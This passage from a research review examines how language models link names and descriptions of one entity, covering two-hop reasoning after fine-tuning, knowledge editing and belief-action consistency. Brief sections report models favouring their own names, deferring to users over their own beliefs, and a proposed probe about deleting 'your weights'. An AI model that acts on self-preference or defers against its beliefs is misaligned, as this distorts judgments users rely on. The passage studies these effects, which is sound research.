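An answer such as "Rome" is better evidence of incoherence, but it doesn't quite prove it. If a model has a credence above 0.75 that gelato came from Portugal, and above 0.75 that Lisbon is Portugal's capital, then by the floor for combined claims its credence in "Lisbon" should be above 0.5, so "Rome" could not be its first choice. The models' credences were probably above 0.75, but Shi recorded only their answers to the separate questions, so this is not certain.

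### What the model has in place of the new country

Shi used activation patching to find out why the second step fails. When a model processes "the country where gelato originated", the hidden state at the end of the phrase should carry the information that later layers use to find the capital. Shi replaced the fine-tuned model's state there with the state that the unedited model forms at the end of "Portugal" in the sentence "This is about Portugal". This should not have helped if fine-tuned models could not combine facts at all.

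Patching in the new country raised accuracy on sentence-completion versions of the 213 questions from 21–28 percent to about 55 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, 35–45 percent for Llama-3-8B and 45–51 percent for Qwen3-8B. The ranges cover ordinary fine-tuning and several other training methods. Patching in the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20 percent, so the improvement depended on which entity the new state represented.

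In a separate test on unedited models, patching worked in early and middle layers but failed in late ones, presumably because the second step was already under way. Shi then blocked attention to the phrase from a given layer onwards to find where the second step stops using it. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, blocking attention to the phrase from layer 24 onwards left nearly all correct answers intact.

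Shi then measured the distance between the state at the end of the phrase and the state for the new entity's name. This distance is the squared length of the difference between the two vectors, divided by the squared length of the vector for the name, so it is 0 when the states are identical. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the median distance over 154 of the questions was 0.70 before the model learned the new fact and 0.79 afterwards. Fine-tuning taught the model to answer "Portugal" but did not bring its state for "the country where gelato originated" any closer to its state for "Portugal".

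A second comparison measured how often the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one. Fine-tuning raised this share from 23 to 38 percent of questions. Before fine-tuning, the models had no reason to connect the phrase with the new entity, so the 23 percent shows that the state can be closer to the new entity without such a connection. These distances are useful as averages, but the distance for a single question is weak evidence of what the model took the phrase to mean.

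The wrong state at the end of the phrase explains much of the failure, but probably not all of it. With the same patch, the fine-tuned models still answered fewer questions than the unedited models, which answered 57 to 68 percent. Fine-tuning also made the models forget 17 to 35 percent of the unrelated facts that Shi checked, and they may have forgotten some of the second facts too. These results support a weaker claim than Shi's conclusion that the fine-tuned models' ability to take the second step is "intact".

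### Training the description to match the name

If the problem is the state at the end of the phrase, training could correct it directly. Shi's method, called LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the usual fine-tuning loss, which is the quantity that training reduces:

- *Reading term*: |*h* − *e*|² / |*e*|². Here *h* is the model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of origin of gelato", and *e* is the unedited model's state at the end of "Portugal" in "This is about Portugal".
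- *Keeping term*: the same kind of distance for three other subjects, such as three other foods, between the model's current state for each phrase and its state before fine-tuning.

The total loss is the usual loss plus 3 × (reading term + keeping term). The reading term pulls the description towards the name, and the keeping term discourages the model from moving every other food to Portugal too. Shi applies both terms at the layer where the second step stops using the phrase (layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B). The model generates the wording of the phrases, and the training includes no two-hop questions.

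The table gives the percentage of the 213 questions that each model answered correctly. The figures in brackets use a stricter score, which counts an answer as wrong if it also names the bridge entity or the old answer.

| Model | Original facts, no fine-tuning | New fact, usual fine-tuning | New fact, LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 (35) | 30 (15) | 71 (50) |
| Llama-3-8B | 51 (30) | 30 (11) | 62 (45) |
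| Qwen3-8B | 52 (37) | 30 (21) | 63 (53) |

In Qwen2.5-7B the median distance at layer 24 fell to 0.16, as expected, because the method trains the model to reduce this distance. The accuracy figures are more informative, because the training never includes the connection between the answers and the new fact. The model also did not need to have seen the exact phrase in training. About three quarters of the questions described the bridge entity in other words, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 69 percent of those correctly, compared with 75 percent of the questions that used the exact phrase.

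Shi also varied what the reading term pulls the phrase towards. Pulling it towards the vector that makes the model *output* the new entity's name gave only 22 to 23 percent, and pulling it towards a different entity gave 15 to 23 percent. The improvement therefore requires the phrase to end up in a state like the one the model forms when it reads the name, and adding a loss at that layer is not enough by itself.

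LEGIBLE also worked on a test by Balesni and colleagues, in which a model learns 20 facts at once about invented people, such as where each one works, and then answers questions about those places. Llama-3-8B answered 17 percent of the 1,380 questions correctly after the usual fine-tuning and 49 percent after LEGIBLE. It answered 67 percent correctly when the questions named the place, which is about the most any method could achieve. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, accuracy on the MQuAKE questions was 38 percent after the usual fine-tuning and 78 percent after LEGIBLE.

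In the table, models use a newly learned fact more often than their original knowledge. That comparison is not exact because the two sets of questions need different second facts, and Portugal's capital, for example, may be easier or harder to know than Italy's. A later experiment avoids this problem by applying LEGIBLE to facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew. The model then correctly answered 89 percent of 203 new two-hop questions about those facts, up from 75 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered its accuracy to 57 percent. LEGIBLE added no information, so the model must have had facts from its original training that it could not fully use through a description. This is some evidence, from one model, that names and descriptions are partly split in ordinary knowledge too.

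LEGIBLE also changes the model's answers about related facts. The models kept only 46 to 66 percent of their correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, such as the origins of other foods. The usual fine-tuning was worse, at 26 to 42 percent, but LEGIBLE still loses at least a third of these answers, so it is not ready for practical use.

All of these results come from one researcher's experiments on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Shi's error margins account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. The patching result most needs independent replication, because the rest of the argument depends on it. The next priority is a test on much larger models.

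### Whether the deficit is in reasoning

Other researchers have treated the two-hop curse as a failure to reason with new facts, one that practice should correct. Shi compared several methods based on this idea or a similar one. CaKE trains the model on practice questions that another language model writes about each new fact. In *self-distillation*, the model writes its own questions, answers them with the new fact in the prompt, and trains on the answers. BRACE attaches the same descriptive phrases to the bridge entity in both facts, so that the model has more chances to connect the facts.

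None of the three came close to LEGIBLE. CaKE scored 27 to 34 percent on the 213 questions, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning, and left the median distance in Qwen2.5-7B at 0.82. Self-distillation scored 34 to 38 percent and BRACE 36 to 37 percent. If the models had lacked only practice, these methods should have done better. But Shi ran the rival methods as well as the new one, and had to adapt BRACE, which was designed for cases where both facts are new. Self-distillation also used only about five practice questions per fact, so more practice, or a different kind, might still work.

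In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for a deficit in reasoning. They trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial world with 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts. The training also included 273,600 two-hop questions with answers, but these used only 95 percent of the facts. The models saw the other 5 percent only as single facts.

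With enough training, the models could answer new two-hop questions if they had practised combining the *second* fact with other facts. If they had only seen the second fact alone, they kept failing however long training continued, even though they knew both facts. Practice at combining the first fact made little difference to these failures.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by what each part of the network learns to do. An eight-layer model finds the answer to a single-fact question by layer 5, and the layers above only convert it into output. For a two-hop question, the model has found only the bridge entity by layer 5, so the upper layers must look up the second fact. They learn to do this only for facts that were used as a second step in training. To test this explanation, the researchers used a linear formula to predict the final hidden state from the state at layer 5. The prediction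 was almost perfect for single facts and clearly worse for two-hop questions, as expected if the upper layers look up a fact only for two-hop questions.

They then changed the network so that it ran the same four layers twice. A fact that those layers learn on the first pass is then also available on the second, when the input is a bridge entity that the model has inferred. Accuracy on the questions that the original network had failed rose to 97 percent when the model had been trained to combine the first fact with others, and to 84 percent when it had not. On ordinary sentences made from Wikidata facts, the figures were 79 and 66 percent.

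These results don't contradict Shi's, because the two studies concern different questions. In the 213 questions from MQuAKE, the new fact comes first and a familiar one second. The small transformers eventually improved on questions of that form too. Their accuracy rose at about the same time as their hidden states for a bridge entity became interchangeable, meaning that the researchers could patch the state from one fact into a question that used another. When the new fact comes first, then, both studies trace the difficulty to how the model represents the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues find a failure of reasoning only when the second fact is the unpractised one. A model that had to combine two new facts could have both problems.

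Some models also struggle to combine facts that are in the prompt, where fine-tuning cannot be the cause. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and gave them prompts that stated three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. Answering the question that followed required both kinds of statement. Only the largest transformers reliably did better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time, and they reached about 50 percent when the prompt contained nothing else. Unlike the models Shi tested, these had not been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison is loose. Still, the result suggests that a better representation of the bridge entity would not remove every difficulty with two-hop questions.

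### What writing out the steps could change

In the MQuAKE tests, the models had only ten tokens for an answer. A model with more tokens could first write "She is a citizen of Japan" and then identify Japan's head of state. The second step would then start from the word "Japan" in the text, so it would no longer depend on the hidden state the model forms for "the country of which she is a citizen".

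Shi did not test written reasoning, but the separate tests give a rough estimate of how much it could help. If a model always took both steps, and still knew each second fact as well as it did before fine-tuning, it should answer at least 83 percent of the 213 questions correctly instead of 30 percent. On the questions about invented people's workplaces, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 17 to 67 percent when the question named the place, and the model should do about as well if it wrote the name itself.

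Written reasoning would not repair the split in the parameters. The model would still fail when it answered immediately or did not identify the need for an intermediate step. That need is easy to identify in a question about "the country of which she is a citizen", but a longer task may depend on her citizenship without mentioning it.

### Aliases and descriptions after an edit

The MQuAKE edits change what a description refers to. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that also changes facts about an entity under its usual name and tests for them under another name or through a description. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. In the *subject-aliasing* test, the model must then name the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, his full name. In another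 test, it must name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is also Prince.

Cohen and colleagues used *knowledge editing* methods, which change selected parameters to replace one fact, on models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-2 and LLaMA. Accuracy with aliases was at least 86.8 percent for every combination of model and method. Accuracy with descriptions was much lower. In GPT-2, the three editing methods each averaged between 14 and 39 percent.

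The high score for aliases does not show that models connect most names for the same thing. The researchers kept only test questions that a model had answered correctly before the edit, which removed aliases it did not recognise. Many aliases also contain the usual name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" contains "Prince", unlike pseudonyms such as "Jack Back".

Two later comparisons found a wider gap between aliases and descriptions. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) used 100 edits from the popular-entity part of RippleEdits, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) used 120 from the same part. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with three editing methods.

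| Comparison | Method | Through an alias | Through a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | AlphaEdit | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Park and colleagues | MEMIT | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| Cao and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B | ROME | 73 | 4 |
| Cao and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B | MEMIT | 79 | 3 |

The zeros in the first comparison may be less decisive than they look, because Park and colleagues do not report which model they edited or how many questions the results are based on. An edit to a popular entity comes with an average of 4.7 alias questions and 3.9 description questions, so 100 edits would have roughly 470 and 390. But when Shi removed questions about things the model did not know, only 25 to 40 description questions remained for 273 popular edits, depending on the model. At that rate, 100 edits would leave between 9 and 15. With 12 questions, a method that succeeded a fifth of the time would have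 a 7 percent chance of getting none right.

MEMIT's 13.1 percent on aliases is a poor measure of how it handles them, because it had probably damaged the model more generally. In the same test, it preserved only 7.4 percent of the facts that should have stayed true alongside the new one, compared with 100 percent for AlphaEdit. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, MEMIT did well on aliases but failed almost completely on descriptions, which were tested for 73 of the 120 edits.

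The largest of these tests of AlphaEdit gave a less extreme result. In 241 of the MQuAKE questions that Shi put to Qwen2.5-7B, the changed fact was about an entity that the question described but did not name. AlphaEdit succeeded on 9 to 10 percent of them. On smaller sets of questions, it succeeded on 2 to 6 percent with Llama-3-8B and 2 to 12 percent with Qwen3-8B. The true success rate therefore seems unlikely to be exactly zero, but it is low.

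The way these methods work suggests why. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit treat part of an early layer as a table that turns a vector *k*, formed at the last token of a name, into a vector *v* that carries facts about the entity. If *W* is the layer's matrix of weights, then *Wk* = *v*. To change the fact, the method chooses a new output *v*\* and adds a matrix Δ to the weights so that (*W* + Δ)*k* = *v*\*. The simplest choice is:

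Δ = (*v*\* − *v*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*·*k*)

If another expression produces the vector *k*′ at the same place, its output changes by (*k*·*k*′) / (*k*·*k*) times the intended amount. This ratio measures the same kind of overlap that caused interference between Mary Stone and Mary Wells. With invented ratios of 0.8 for "Prince Roger Nelson" and 0.1 for "the founder of Paisley Park Records", the alias receives 80 percent of the intended change and the description 10 percent. The actual methods use more elaborate formulas that depend on overlap in a similar way.

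The model has to identify the founder of Paisley Park Records before it can represent Prince, and by then the computation may be past the layers that the method changed. For a familiar alias, the early layers may already have produced a vector close to the one for the usual name. If so, success with aliases is evidence that the model represents the two names alike at that point, at least when the names do not share words.

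A model doesn't need to store a new fact that is in its prompt. When Cohen and colleagues put new facts in GPT-3's prompt, it answered all the alias questions about popular entities and 66 percent of the description questions. But the approach is not reliable. Cao and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B with a different form of prompt and found accuracy of 5 percent on alias questions and zero on description questions.

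Ordinary fine-tuning seems to handle descriptions far better than AlphaEdit. Shi found that fine-tuned models correctly answered 81 to 89 percent of MQuAKE questions whose answer was the newly taught word. But a fine-tuned model may give the new answer to any question that resembles its training sentences. The same models lost more than half of their correct answers about other subjects of the same relation. A model taught that Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's sibling might also name him as the sibling of many other musicians. It would then pass the Paisley Park test without connecting the founder to Prince. A fair test therefore needs matching questions about other people, such as the founder of another record label, for whom the answer should not change.

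## Whether splits reach preferences and actions

A model's split representation of Jack Back can lead it to give a user a wrong answer. If the split also affects what the model prefers and does, a model that books musicians could turn down the man a user told it to hire.

### Wanting to meet someone and avoiding her

*Solving Frege's Puzzle* (Heck 2012) describes Sally, who is obsessed with the novelist Rosamond Smith. When she sees a sign for a book signing with Joyce Carol Oates, she doesn't rush in for an autograph, because she doesn't know that Smith is Oates's pen name. Suppose Sally also dislikes the books she has read under Oates's own name, and crosses the road to avoid Oates even though she wants to meet Smith more than anyone else.

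This is hard to explain if all that matters about a belief or desire is which person it concerns. Sally would want to meet Oates, believe that Oates was in the shop, and have no reason to stay outside. One might reply that she lacks the further belief that her favourite novelist is in the shop. Heck argues that a similar proposal only moves the problem. Sally believes that Smith is her favourite novelist, which on this simple view is the same as believing that Oates is. She also believes that Oates is in the shop, so the view cannot explain why she doesn't conclude that her favourite novelist is there.

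Heck's solution is that "Oates is in the shop" and "Smith is in the shop" express two beliefs with the same content. The beliefs explain different behaviour because they connect differently with Sally's other beliefs. She can combine two beliefs about "Oates" directly, but to combine one with a belief about "Smith" she needs the premise that Oates is Smith. Heck calls beliefs *formally related* when they combine without such a premise. Some beliefs must be formally related, because if every inference about Oates needed the premise that Oates is Oates, using that premise would require another such premise, and so on without end.

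Heck doesn't think such cases are rare. People often see someone they know by name but not by sight, and Heck once watched a cat through a window for a minute or two before realising it was Joe, an indoor cat that had escaped.

If a model's facts and goals are unconnected in the same way, stating the missing premise in the prompt should change what the model does. An experimenter can test this without first determining the content of the model's beliefs.

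McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, extends Kripke's puzzle from belief to desire. Pierre reads a French book mostly about Kensington and wants to visit "Londres", then reads an English book mostly about Hackney and wants not to visit "London". McGinn adds that the puzzle does not depend on names. Pierre could form the two desires by walking through two districts without realising they are in the same city, and an animal that cannot speak could make a similar mistake.

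McGinn concludes that Pierre has contradictory desires. But conflicting desires are weaker evidence of a fault than conflicting beliefs. Someone who knows that Londres is London may want to go for the museums and want not to go because of the cost. Conflicting intentions are stronger evidence, since nobody who knows that the names refer to one city can sensibly intend both to visit it this summer and not to. So if a model lists attractions under one name and drawbacks under the other, that is little evidence of a split. To show one, the model's overall preference or choice has to change with the name.

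### From recognising a name to making a choice

Suppose a user tells a model to book David Guetta for Saturday, and an agency's list shows that Jack Back is free. To make the right booking by reasoning from what it knows, the model has to succeed at four steps, which a researcher can check separately.

| Step | What the model has to do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Connect "Jack Back" with Guetta | Ask whether the names belong to one man |
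| Recall | Use what it stores under "David Guetta" when it reads "Jack Back" | Ask the same factual questions under both names |
| Valuation | Rate the same booking equally under both names | Ask how well the booking meets the user's request, changing only the name |
| Choice | Act on the rating | Let the model accept or decline the booking, changing only the name |

A model that fails to recognise the name is in Sally's position, and its choice may be reasonable given what it believes. If it recognises the name but rates the bookings differently, its ratings may be jointly incoherent, depending on how confident it is of the identity and whether the name itself has value to the user. If it rates them equally and still declines one, the problem is that its actions don't follow its ratings, and the split is not the obvious cause.

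Equal ratings don't prove that the model has connected the names, either. Heck gives the example of Lex Luthor, who wants to destroy Superman and later also wants to destroy Clark Kent because he thinks Kent is passing information to Superman. Luthor still doesn't know that they are the same man. Similarly, a model might rate Guetta and Jack Back equally for unrelated reasons.

The researcher can then add "Jack Back is David Guetta" to the prompt. If the model now makes the booking, it probably lacked the link between the two names or had failed to use it. But the added sentence may also hint at what the user wants, so a control prompt should instead include an equally prominent fact about Jack Back that doesn't identify him.

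### How far actions depart from beliefs under one name

A model's actions can fail to match its beliefs even when the name never changes, so a mismatch does not prove a split. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

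In their betting experiment, they asked each model for the probability of future events, using 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed the model a market price for each event and asked it to bet part of $100 in line with its own beliefs. If "Yes" costs 0.45, a model that gives the event a probability of 0.55 should bet on "Yes", and one that gives it 0.35 should bet on "No". No model chose the side that fitted its stated belief in more than 79 percent of cases, and the GPT models chose the other side in most cases.

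The models also bet the wrong amounts. In one version, Pal and colleagues told them to maximise the expected logarithm of their money. The best bet on "Yes" is then (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*) of the model's money, where *p* is its credence and *m* the price. Most models' bets were further from this amount than bets of zero would have been.

Pal and colleagues checked whether the models understood the task by asking them to bet on a fair coin at prices of 0.25 and 0.75. Six of the seven always chose the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also bet the right amount. Gemma chose the wrong side in two of its four tests. So an inability to work out a bet doesn't explain the mismatch in the stronger models.

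A change of belief might explain why a model bet against its earlier estimate. The betting prompt told the model to form its own estimate, which could differ from the one it gave earlier without seeing a price. Learning from the price is not a good explanation by itself, because it should move the estimate towards the price but not past it, leaving the better side of the bet unchanged. The prompt's wording may have mattered more. The Metaculus prompt that Pal and colleagues print includes a sample bet on "Yes" and none on "No", whereas the coin-toss prompt has one of each. A consistent bias towards "Yes" would fit their finding that a model largely chose the same side whether it was maximising money or its logarithm. Comparing each bet with the estimate the model formed while betting would help show whether a change of belief explains the bets.

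Their second experiment tested how models revise a belief. The models saw some of a patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and estimated the probability of diabetes. They then saw the remaining measurements and gave a new estimate. Let *p* be the first estimate, *L* the model's probability for the new measurements if the patient has diabetes, and *M* its probability for them if not. By Bayes' theorem, the second estimate should be:

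*Lp* / (*Lp* + *M*(1 − *p*))

With invented values of 0.3 for *p*, 0.6 for *L* and 0.2 for *M*, the result is 0.56, so a model that answered 0.8 would be off by 0.24. Llama, the most consistent of the seven models, had a typical error of about that size (measured as the square root of the average squared error), and Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of about 0.5. Anyone would find it hard to state the probability of a particular set of measurements, so some of this error may lie in *L* and *M* instead of the second estimate. But for every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate also predicted the actual diagnosis less well than the first, even though the model had more information about the patient by then.

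That result makes comparisons between names harder to interpret. If a model does worse after a prompt adds a second name and some facts, the extra material may have caused the drop whether or not the model had connected the names.

The results of the third experiment depended heavily on how Pal and colleagues measured belief. They told each model that its answer was wrong, or asked it to reconsider, and checked whether it gave up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones. They scored this from +1, for a model that always became more likely to keep its answer as its confidence rose, to −1 for the reverse. On short factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 when they took its confidence from the probabilities of "true" and "false" as a verdict on its answer. It scored +0.64 when they took its confidence from how often 100 repeated answers agreed. The same model therefore looked severely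 inconsistent under the first measure but fairly sensible under the second.

Newer work is more favourable to stated beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which studies decisions that depend on an unknown yes-or-no fact, reports that the probabilities models state are relatively good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models. But beliefs that match a model's actions can still be incoherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truly hold beliefs that do not fully obey the laws of probability. Such a decision maker could report different credences for Guetta and Jack Back and act faithfully on both.

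Every model therefore needs its own baseline. If a model bets against its stated belief a fifth of the time when the belief and the bet use the same name, it has to do so clearly more often when they use different names before any of the inconsistency can be attributed to the change of name. The baseline matters most for fine-tuned models, which supply much of the evidence about newly learned facts. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, which were chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a change of answer. The frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models fine-tuned on narrow tasks typically did so often.

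### Letters that treat one drug as two

Some requests ask a model to act as if one thing were two. Chen and colleagues, for example, asked models to write letters recommending a generic drug over its own brand-name version. On the four-step account, the models seem to recognize that both names refer to the same drug but fail at the choice step. A split could keep a model from using what it recognizes, but deference to the user already seemed the more likely cause, and further details of the experiment support that explanation.

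Chen and colleagues also reversed the roles of the brand and generic names and found similar results. If the models had treated the names as two drugs and preferred one of them, they should have resisted one request more than the other. A simpler explanation is that the user's instruction determined which drug the letter recommended.

The choice of drugs also suggests that unfamiliarity with the names doesn't explain why GPT-4 wrote the letters. The researchers ranked drugs by how often their generic names appeared in large collections of training text, and took about ten from each of five bands, from the most common to those ranked around 400th. If unfamiliarity were the reason, GPT-4 should have refused at least some requests about the most familiar drugs, but it refused none until the prompt gave it permission to.

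A model can refuse a request without recognizing that two names refer to the same thing. When the prompt both allowed Llama-3-8B to refuse and told it to recall how the names correspond, refusals without a correct explanation rose from 1 to 33 out of 50. The model may have become more cautious without using the fact that the names were equivalent. Chen and colleagues therefore counted refusals that explained the mistake separately from those that did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the replies, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers on 49 of the 50 replies they checked.

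Fine-tuning on drug requests also made models more likely to refuse similar requests about singers, places, and writers and their pseudonyms. This broader improvement could still come from a general tendency to refuse such requests.

The letters cannot show whether a model has a split, because a model that didn't know the names referred to the same thing would write the same letter as one that knew and deferred.

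### Testing a preference without prompting it

A better test would hide the user's preference and ask the model to make a choice. Shares would work well because investors refer to them by both the company's name and a ticker, the short code an exchange uses. A researcher could give a model the same financial report about "Alphabet's class A shares" and "GOOGL", and ask how much of $100 to invest under each description.

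The full description matters because a ticker identifies a class of share, not a company. Alphabet's non-voting shares trade as GOOG, so a model could reasonably value "Alphabet shares" and "GOOGL" differently. The researcher should also ask whether the two descriptions refer to the same shares, repeat each question under the same description, and offer to swap one holding for the other for a small fee. A model that said it was almost certain the shares were the same and still paid for the swap would be harder to excuse than one that wrote a misleading letter on request.

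Pal and colleagues did not vary the name, and Chen and colleagues asked for persuasion rather than a choice, so neither group ran a test of this kind. Their results are at best indirect evidence about whether a split changes what a model prefers.

### When the thing with two names is the model

A chatbot can refer to itself as "I" and also process text that refers to it by its product name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested whether models favour their own names and found that the result depended on whether the prompt connected the name with "you".

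Researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "failure", and asked each model to write either its own name or a rival's after each word. A score of 50 percent means no preference, and 100 percent means that the model put its own name after every good word and the rival's after every bad one. On the companies' public websites, the average scores ranged from 87 to 98 percent.

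The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through its API, the interface for programmers, which does not add the website's hidden instructions. GPT-4o scored 53 percent against Gemini and 51 percent against Claude. Lehr and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o could not identify itself without those instructions. They added one line that identified it either correctly or as the rival in the comparison. The table gives the average preference for the model's real name.

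| Comparison | Line gave the real name | Line gave the rival's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: "GPT" over "Gemini" | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o: "GPT" over "Claude" | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: "Gemini" over "GPT" | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: "Gemini" over "Claude" | 89.5% | 11.8% |

The line also changed the models' ratings of other things. When told it was "ChatGPT", GPT-4o gave a medical chatbot an average safety rating of 4.77 if the description said it ran on GPT and 4.61 if it said Gemini. When told it was "Gemini", it gave 4.57 for the GPT version and 5.12 for the Gemini version. In 20 of 24 such comparisons, the models rated the option that matched their assigned identity significantly higher. The comparisons also covered job candidates who praised one of the models and security software built on one of them. Most of the differences were only a fraction of a point.

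Some attitudes barely changed when the model went by another name. Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred the name "Sundar Pichai" (Google's chief executive) to "Sam Altman" (OpenAI's) 96 percent of the time under its own name and 95 percent as "ChatGPT".

These results are good evidence that a statement of identity can change a model's valuations. They fit Heck's account, in which an attitude attached to "I" transfers to "GPT" only through the premise that I am GPT. Without that premise, GPT-4o would be like Pierre, missing a fact but not contradicting itself. However, the direct evidence that it lacked the fact is weak. When the researchers asked GPT-4o which version of Claude it was, it answered "Claude 2.0", but the question presupposed that it was Claude.

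A second explanation is that the added line gave the model a role. We might expect a character called Gemini to speak well of Gemini, and a model that predicts text could play that character without any earlier preference for "I". Lehr and colleagues also used the name of a fictional model, Kingo, and the model preferred that name too. They take this as evidence that a preference for "I" carried over to the name, since the model could have had no earlier attitude to Kingo. But a model playing the role of Kingo would also favor Kingo.

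On either explanation, the link between "I" and the name was in the prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model that has stored the link in its parameters would use it. It also compares different models rather than describing one model in two ways. In a substitution test, researchers would first measure how confident the model is that it is GPT-4o, then ask it to rate a medical chatbot "that runs on you" and an otherwise identical one "that runs on GPT-4o".

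Such a test has to specify what "you" refers to. "GPT" names a family of models, and "ChatGPT" names a product whose underlying model changes. "You" might mean the model's parameters (its *weights*), the character it presents, or a single conversation. The same weights can run thousands of conversations at once, and a company can retrain the weights while trying to keep the character. If a model would rather be identified with its character than with its weights, it may be choosing between two things rather than valuing one thing in two ways. To avoid this, a researcher could ask GPT-4o in one conversation whether the company should delete "the weights of GPT-4o" and in another whether it should delete "your weights", so that both phrases refer to the same thing.

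## Finding a split from outputs alone

With most commercial models, a researcher can see the answers but not the hidden states. Answers are enough to find many splits if the test also measures the model's identity beliefs and how often its answers change for no good reason. Neither RedirectQA nor the drug-name test RABBITS measured a model's credence in each identity. A fuller test has six steps:

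1. Choose pairs of co-referring descriptions, and mix in pairs that refer to different things.
2. Ask whether the two descriptions in each pair refer to the same thing, once in each order.
3. Ask a factual question under each description, in separate conversations.
4. Reword the question and ask it again under one of the descriptions, to measure noise.
5. Repeat the question from step 3 with the identity stated in the prompt.
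6. Ask a question that needs a fact from each description.

An example of the last step is asking "How old was Jack Back when he released his first record?" The model may store the date of birth under "David Guetta" and the record's release date under "Jack Back".

### Why each step needs a control

The pairs that refer to different things are a check on "yes" answers, because a model that says "yes" to every pair has not shown that it knows any of the identities. A "no" can also mislead. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, asked GPT-3.5 whether Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, a date that models had supplied earlier. It said no, then explained that Disney was born on December 5, 1901. Asking for a short explanation and reversing the order of the names help catch answers like this.

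Separate conversations matter because a model can make its second answer fit its first. Filbry and colleagues tested three laws of probability, including extensionality, on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, with ten sets of forecasting questions for each law. When the probabilities came from separate conversations, they broke the law in more than half the sets for almost every combination of model and law. In a single conversation, Gemini broke the laws in 10 percent of sets and Gemma in one set out of 30.

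Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the laws but lack a common representation that lasts across conversations. They may be right, but any difference between the probabilities for two wordings violates extensionality, so ordinary noise could produce many of the violations. This is a reason to measure noise before attributing the violations to a change of name.

Repeating the same question may not reveal all of this noise. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, gave models questions with two or more correct answers. The models' average consistency ranged from 67 to 82 percent, but even consistent models usually gave significant probability to alternative answers. Rewording the question can lead a model to give one of those answers instead.

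The sentence that states the identity needs a control too, as in the booking example. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's opinions could shift even when the added text was its own earlier response, and that some false statements made correct answers more likely. A suitable control has the same form but is about someone else, such as "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens". If this sentence improves the answers about Jack Back as much as "Jack Back is David Guetta" does, the improvement doesn't come from the identity.

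### What the patterns indicate

| Likely explanation | Identity belief | Answers under the two descriptions | Effect of stating the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the identity | Low | Differ more than reworded questions do | Answers agree |
| Knowledge not used | High | Differ more than reworded questions do | Answers agree |
| Ambiguity | High or low | One answer is right about someone else with that name | Answers agree, as they also do if the prompt says which person it means |
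| Noise | High or low | Differ about as much as reworded questions do | Little change |
| Deference to the prompt | High | May agree or differ | Answers follow the stated identity even when it is false |

Deference to the prompt could also explain why the answers agree after the prompt states the identity, but not why they differed before. To test for deference, the researcher can state a false identity, such as "Jack Back is the actor Jack Black", and ask for Jack Back's nationality. If the model had confidently identified him as Guetta but now answers "American", it has followed the prompt against its own belief. The earlier identification matters because a model that had no idea who Jack Back was could reasonably believe the prompt.

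A model may agree with the true statement only out of deference. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) note in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?* that persuasion can lead models to adopt false beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes that a model should not, on average, defer more often when it is more confident. So the false statement should have less effect on pairs where the model's identity belief is high. If it has just as much effect there, agreement after the true statement is poor evidence that the model recovered something it knew.

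If the answers still differ when the prompt states that the two names or descriptions refer to the same thing, a lack of that information cannot be the whole explanation. But the model might also fail to use other facts from the prompt, so the researcher should check whether it can apply an equally simple statement about something with only one name.

A question that needs two facts has to be compared with a similar question whose facts are both stored under one name. Suppose a model knows when David Guetta was born and when he released his first record under the alias Jack Back. If it can say how old Guetta was when he released his first album, but not how old Jack Back was when he released his first record, it probably stores the two dates under different names.

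### An example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 co-referring pairs, using one question for each pair. The answer changes in 18 percent of pairs when the name changes and in 7 percent when only the question's wording changes. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Changes with the wording | Does not change with the wording |
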